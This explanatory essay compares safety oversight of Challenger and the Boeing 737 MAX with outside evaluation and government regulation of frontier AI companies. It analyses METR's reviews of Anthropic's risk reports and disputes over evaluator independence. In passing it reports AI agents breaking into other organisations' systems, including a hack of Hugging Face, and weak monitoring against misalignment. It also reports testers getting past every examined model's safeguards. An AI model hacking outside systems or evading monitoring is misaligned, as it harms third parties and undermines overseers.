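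Much less of the argument reached the people above them. At about 11.30 that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. He warned Aldrich that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. The launch rules required a discussion of weather in the recovery area but had no entry for joint temperature. At five in the morning Marshall's director, William Lucas, learned that some people at Thiokol had been worried and that the matter was settled. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of the engineers opposed the launch. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, said they had heard nothing of Thiokol's objections.

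### Bad communication or gradual acceptance

The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch Challenger would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. It criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of passing them on, and Thiokol's managers for overruling their engineers to accommodate a major customer. On this account, particular people kept an existing warning from reaching those who made the final decision.

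In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the failure began much earlier, as engineers and managers together came to treat damaged seals as normal, which she calls the "normalization of deviance". When damage that nobody had predicted first appeared, the team treated it as an increased risk, found a local cause, made a fix and ran tests showing that the seal could tolerate that much erosion. The next few flights might show no damage, which seemed to confirm the fix. When worse damage appeared, the team compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Each decision looked reasonable, but the amount of damage they would accept kept growing.

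Senior officials could not easily correct the team. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so reviewers depended on summaries from the people who worked on each one. They questioned those people aggressively, but could challenge only what they had been shown. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the division of labour keeps information from reviewers even when nobody is hiding it.

In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan recalls choosing the Challenger disaster as an example of organisational misconduct and picking the three most controversial apparent rule violations to study. Thirteen months into the project, she discovered from NASA's procedures that the managers had followed the rules. She concluded that the disaster was the result of a mistake rather than misconduct.

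The two accounts disagree about whether NASA's reporting rules were broken. The Rogers Commission cites a requirement to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which was not done for the O-rings. Vaughan maintains that no violations occurred. Mulloy's call about the parachutes supports her, since he seems to have reported only what the launch rules required him to discuss. If she is right, stricter enforcement would not have helped much.

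Vaughan's explanation works less well for Boisjoly, whose 1985 memorandum described the accepted position on the joint as mistaken. But he had been willing to keep flying in ordinary temperatures, and according to Vaughan all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the seals, not a catastrophe. Her account also overlaps with that of the Rogers Commission, which found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks, apparently because they had "got away with it last time". Vaughan mainly adds an explanation of how careful people could do this while believing they were being rigorous.

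Challenger is the usual example of engineers who did their duty and were overruled, and it shows that a sense of personal duty can survive heavy pressure. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing after his company had changed its position. But he and Boisjoly had no power to stop the launch, and Lund, who might have stopped it, was an engineer himself. People who see judging risk as a shared task can point out that less courage would have been needed under better arrangements, such as giving someone the job of plotting every flight against temperature or of asking who bore the burden of proof.

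### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

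NASA's officials pointed to their record of success, but the shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost exactly 1. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have ended up favouring the managers' figure by only 56 per cent to 44. A single loss is much stronger evidence, because it is a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure. Earlier rockets offered better evidence than the shuttle's own short record. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate for each booster slightly below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000.

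Engineers disagreed with one another, as well as with managers, about the risk of failure in the space shuttle's main engines. NASA's managers put the chance of an engine failure ending a mission at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than NASA's, so an employer's interests may affect a risk estimate as much as the estimator's job title does.

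Feynman offers two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated to protect NASA's funding, or they may have believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He also describes how the standards weakened. Tests had shown that an O-ring would still seal with a cut three times as deep as the erosion on an earlier flight, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compares it to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which means the design has failed even though the beam has some strength left.

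Feynman found the same decline in the rules for the engines' turbine blades. NASA seems to have started with the practice for aircraft engines, under which two samples must run without failure for twice the permitted time, and a cracked blade counts as a failure. Later, NASA limited some blades to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had first seen cracks, so the twofold margin had disappeared. Eventually, people argued that a blade had failed only if it broke right through. Feynman admits that this might have been safe, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he objects that nobody knew whether they did.

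Gradual acceptance was common at NASA but not inevitable, since the shuttle's computer software escaped this decline. A separate group tested each new program as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious. Feynman considered the system excellent, although managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, 189 on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 less than five months later. In both, a faulty sensor set off software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The sensor measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed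 how the aircraft handled.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a warning that was only partly passed on before the first crash. The day before, MCAS activated wrongly on the same Lion Air aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power with two switches. They landed safely. The captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew knew something had gone wrong but not how the previous crew had saved the flight.

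Much more information had been lost during certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work, an arrangement called delegated certification. Since 2009, the FAA has authorised a unit inside Boeing to check designs and test results against the regulations on the agency's behalf, while Boeing pays the unit's members. The FAA chooses which approvals to keep for itself, usually those that look new or critical. Earlier representatives had dealt directly with the FAA, but members of the new unit reported through Boeing's managers.

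Deciding what to keep requires knowing which features are critical, and MCAS became more critical as the design developed. Boeing first intended it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let each activation move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment covering the change. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but that key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not.

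In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing did not tell the FAA that a test pilot in its own simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Designers generally assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system in the documents submitted for certification. Boeing had given different groups separate pieces of information, which made the system's overall effect hard to recognise. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff, the employees who speak for the regulator. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential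 undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions and does not show that any particular approval was wrong. Still, delegation has a serious weakness if more than a quarter of these employees are afraid to report interference.

The MAX fits the view of risk as a shared task better than Challenger does, because no single person seems to have known about the stronger software, the single sensor, the simulator result and the missing page in the manual. Even so, individuals did raise doubts. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The House Committee found that Boeing dismissed such concerns or dealt with them inadequately, according to the aviation news site AirInsight (2020). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports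 that the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts. An engineer who knew only some of the facts could ask a good question and accept a reassuring answer from someone who knew only some of the others. The duty to speak up still matters, but at Boeing it needed to include finding out what had changed elsewhere.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over about 45 years, or one every three years. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, assuming that a notice to pilots would control the risk in the meantime. This time the regulator had the warning but misjudged what risk was acceptable.

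### Why regulators delegate

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft proved that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is severe, but its argument is largely persuasive. As at NASA, following the procedure had reassured people about assumptions that the procedure did not test.

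The FAA still has good reasons to delegate checks to manufacturers. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft in more detail than any government office could, and they can examine a design while it is still easy to change. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Airliners had become very safe during decades in which manufacturers' staff did much of the checking. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound, though it recommended improvements. The Challenger disaster also weakens the case for moving all the checking inside the government, because Marshall was part of NASA and its managers still failed to pass on what they knew.

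Expertise justifies asking Boeing's engineers to run the tests and explain the results, but it is a weaker reason for having them communicate with the regulator through their managers. It also doesn't enable the FAA to notice when a minor feature becomes dangerous. For that, the agency needs its own engineers who know enough to ask difficult questions. Its office overseeing Boeing had around 40 people, compared with some 1,500 in the company's delegated unit. An outside check is also much less useful if the checker starts from the manufacturer's assumptions.

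Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals whom a manufacturer chooses for its unit, and those individuals can talk to the agency directly. Supervisors who interfere with them face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. These rules closely match the failures of the MAX. The disclosure rule would have covered MCAS, but it still depends on people at the manufacturer recognising that a change matters. Thiokol and Marshall failed for years to recognise that ring damage mattered, even though they had a damaged ring to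 examine.

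## Outside reviewers of AI companies' risk assessments

The Federal Aviation Administration had the legal power to question Boeing about MCAS, but it did not know what to ask. People who check an AI company's assessment of its own models have the same difficulty, and they usually lack the legal power too. Many work for nonprofit research groups. They do the review at the company's invitation, and the company largely decides what they see, how long the review lasts and sometimes what they may publish.

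### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer with access to a model can run her own tests on it. She can also check the company's evidence, for instance by comparing its summary of a staff survey with the answers people gave. Or she can take the evidence as given and ask whether it supports the conclusion. These kinds of review catch different mistakes. Someone who reads only the argument may notice a missing step but won't notice a wrong number. At Lamington, rereading the old borehole records could not have revealed the gravel under the pier.

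Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They propose three levels of access because the European Union's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. At the lowest level, evaluators can question the model but learn little else about it. At the middle level, they get a partial view of its inner workings and substantial information. At the highest, they can examine and alter the model, with comprehensive information about how the company built it. For example, if a model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, evaluators at the lowest level may never learn whether it can answer them. Those at the highest level can retrain the model and ask again.

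*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, ranks audits by how much confidence they justify, using four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditors still take a good deal on trust. The highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The recommendations are modest, but they suit the state of the field. After a pilot review in 2025, evaluators at METR acknowledged that their practices would not have withstood a developer who tried to game the process.

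### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It has tested models for several companies, and since 2025 it has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic assesses how dangerous its own models are. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is based on the report itself, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

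On 8 May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

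A small survey is weak evidence even when everyone gives the same answer. Suppose one employee in ten believes that a model can do a researcher's job. The chance that 15 employees picked at random will all say it cannot is

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. METR found a gap in the reasoning as well. Anthropic had considered whether a model could automate research completely, but a model that only made researchers much faster could contribute to the same danger.

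METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but the argument in Anthropic's report was too weak to establish it. This matters because a company that reasons the same way about its next model may be wrong.

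METR had seen material that the public had not, such as internal research tests and the survey, but it did not examine whether Anthropic was justified in leaving that material out of the report. Anthropic planned to correct the report after reading METR's review, so METR published two versions of the review, one for the report it first received and one for the expected revision, and recommended the first.

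Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the report's section on this risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

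The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a judgement that no one could have reached from the published report alone.

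Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic allowed a review this critical, which is some evidence that it was not using its veto to protect its reputation. But reviewers who know about a veto may write more cautiously, and the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

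### A finding with most of the evidence removed

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz quotes their list of available evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met the evaluators often and collected data for them. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

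METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate was based partly on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, because the index favours tasks that a computer can check and the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

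METR also thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but it had weaker grounds for this. The index measures how fast the models improve, but not why. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found that interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff were consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR had criticised this kind of survey evidence in May, and it warned again that staff surveys were hard to interpret. The evaluators also had other evidence, most of which readers cannot assess.

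METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could state its general conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful in reaching them. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal, because readers could not examine the evidence themselves.

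Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because the danger under study was AI progress that outruns people's ability to control it. Withholding such information also benefits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material matters for safety and how much for competition.

The redactions would matter less if evaluators had settled methods. A financial auditor can keep a client's books private and still give a useful opinion, because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because the science of how people might lose control of AI is young, companies seldom make claims about it that anyone could cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled way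 to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion, some weeks before the November assessment. If she is right, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about what it means. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, perhaps by subpoena, so that somebody besides METR and Anthropic could judge it without competitors seeing it.

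According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they seem to have changed their minds because of the internal data. That is a modest reason to trust them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had written about this risk in August. METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it pointed to future models rather than those of the summer. METR's view is less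 comfortable for Anthropic because it implies that the company may have missed its own warning sign in the summer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR carried out the November assessment under an older arrangement. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development and promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. A White House accord that AI executives signed later that month also called for outside auditors or evaluators.

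Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants outside reviewers. Anthropic wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let outsiders study the information and publish their conclusions. The aim is for them to understand the company's systems nearly as well as the company does.

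By 15 October six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they could use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams but had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

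Anthropic reserves this access for the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Control over publication is easier to justify here than elsewhere, since a careless sentence about a weapon could help someone build one. But reviewers of this subject also need to be able to speak freely. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its automated classifiers for eleven months, and it revised its estimate of chemical and biological risk as a result. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

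In September Anthropic announced a commercial firm as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Accenture's staff will have access "comparable to an employee's" and can watch models during training and talk to employees directly. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. They were still settling the details at the time of the announcement.

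OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November offer less. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information and will choose which employees Apollo talks to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will help find and correct undesired behaviour during training, so it may later have to judge models it helped fix.

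The parent organisation of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI, but Mowshowitz (2026), who is more sympathetic, reaches a similar verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He calls the assessors credible and the investigations valuable, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

### Money, access and the next invitation

On 18 September evaluators and researchers published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control of their findings and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also said an evaluating organisation should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, accept payment that depends on its findings, or have other significant commercial business with the company. More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

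The arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with the last of those conditions. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, and the two companies also do business together, since Accenture helps firms and governments deploy AI. Anthropic uses a different test of independence, which requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could pass that test but fail the letter's, because it could survive losing Anthropic as a client but would still prefer to keep it. A critical report might also discourage other clients from buying AI services. Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI may make it a better evaluator in some respects, but does not remove the conflict of interest.

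METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates and relies on donations. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. However, METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as evaluations. More importantly, it depends on the companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know this privilege "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

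The best evidence of that drawback comes from METR itself. In July 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports their admission that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Some of Boeing's delegated staff feared the consequences of reporting interference by their employer. METR's investigators had a more public-spirited fear, but it also gave them a reason to be lenient with the company.

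Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Requiring approval only for new evaluators may simply be a way to protect confidential information, but it would also reward evaluators for being agreeable early on.

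Other critics object to reviewers' personal and professional ties to AI companies as much as to their contracts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to disqualify itself if it were held to accountants' rules. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes people moving between AI companies, evaluation groups and the charities that fund both the research and the evaluators. For example, the chief executive of one evaluation group used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

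Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's written independence standard omits recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while negotiating for a post at the company under review. That gap looks easy to close, but social ties would be harder to rule out, because few people know how to test these models and many of them learned at the companies or alongside people who work there. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", which goes further than his evidence. He documents connections but no softened findings, and METR has twice told Anthropic that the company's reports did not support their conclusions well enough, although readers cannot see any criticisms that an evaluator chose to leave out.

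### Six people and 481 million transcripts

Several security specialists commented on METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but wrote, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and Krell pointed out that bank examiners work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people trying to keep up with an employee's share of documents while designing their own tests will leave a lot unread.

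The number of records supports him. While investigating cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. If six people spent one minute on each flagged transcript and worked 1,800 hours a year, they would need

9,200,000 / (60 × 6 × 1,800) ≈ 14 years

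Anthropic had Claude do the second review. The outside investigators at OpenAI also delegated much of their reading to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A larger team might have read more of the data, but it would still have had to wait for OpenAI to provide the rest.

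Gyges's main objection would still apply if Anthropic let in many more evaluators. Bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR can publish its disagreement with a risk report but cannot stop a release. Anthropic concedes that the comparison with banks is imperfect.

Few in the industry want outsiders to take over the judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the largest developers, regards outside assessment as a complement to companies' internal work rather than a replacement. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, puts even more of the burden on companies, arguing that any company unsure of its product's safety should not release it. The Forum's view is sensible given what each group can do, because employees see a model every day while outsiders arrive late and in small numbers. It is less satisfactory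 when the two disagree, because the company then decides whether its critics are right.

One of the break-ins shows how a company's own searches and outside review can fit together. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR when they came across a set that the first search had missed. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January. METR had not yet examined anything, but the planned outside review had prompted Anthropic's staff to look again.

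## What governments decide about releasing AI models

Unlike METR, a government can keep an AI model off the market if it has legal authority or the company agrees. In nuclear power and aviation, the company supplies the evidence, while the regulator sets the standard and can shut the plant or ground the aircraft. American and European authorities do less of this for AI models, and much of what the American government does in this area is secret.

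### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests AI models but is not a regulator, so others must decide whether a model's safeguards are strong enough. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. In December 2025 the institute reported that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had examined. They needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Developers can use such results to fix weaknesses.

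The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to models before release. The White House then had CAISI take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

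CAISI kept testing, but other researchers could no longer learn the results. OpenAI and other companies urged officials to preserve CAISI's powers. Developers had worked with CAISI since the Biden administration and may have preferred a familiar civilian tester to security officials who might delay a release.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

*Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Legislators have therefore acted mostly in the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, summarise their risk assessment when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

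New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They later amended it to resemble California's law and removed the ban.

Under both laws, the company supplies the evidence and chooses its own standard, and the state can punish it for breaking its promises. This power is modest, but it makes it harder for a company to weaken its commitments quietly. In California, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. xAI dropped its draft thresholds without explanation in 2025, but it would now have to explain a similar change to a framework already in force.

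### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did, but they still have to obey the Act.

The Code asks each company to write down in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, the company defines measurable risk tiers, usually based on the model's abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company can proceed with developing or selling the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.

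The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's ability, the model may improve after release, and attackers may defeat the safeguards. Suppose a company decides that a model able to complete 50 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks would be unacceptable. If its tests could understate the model's score by 10 percentage points, and better tools could add another 5 after release, it should act when the measured score reaches

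50 − 10 − 5 = 35 per cent

The Code does not supply any of these numbers, so the company chooses the 50 as well as estimating the 10 and the 5.

Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company picks the evaluators, so the commercial and social ties that critics have found in the United States could arise in Europe too.

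The Code separates four jobs within the company. Managers own the risks that their work creates, a risk officer or similar person supports and monitors those managers, an internal or external auditor checks whether the arrangements work, and a board committee oversees everything. At Boeing, delegated staff reported to the regulator through managers who wanted the aircraft approved. The Code's separation would help with that problem if the people who check managers could report to the board without going through them.

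The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, receives the company's framework and a report on each model but does not license releases. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and require them to restrict or recall a model. The state therefore has its largest role after the release. A company proposes the standard and applies it first, and officials can later find its reasoning inadequate. This resembles the British duty to make nuclear risks as low as reasonably practicable, except that British inspectors also have a published upper limit on risk and the Commission does not.

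### Early access under the June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order directs officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. They work with the government to choose those partners.

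An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If new models appear about every two months, as Mowshowitz estimates, a 90-day review could have lasted until a model's successor was ready.

The order lets the government choose the standard, but only for hacking. It provides no benchmark for help with biological weapons. It also expressly gives no power to require a licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have required one anyway without a law authorizing it.

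Officials finished the detailed framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Companies at the White House meeting agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reports, but the public and much of the industry do not know the thresholds, the models covered or the trusted partners. Companies that were not invited had to guess what it said, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework applies to closed models that companies submit voluntarily. It does not restrict open models once developers have released them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who says it was never the right tool for advanced Chinese open models.

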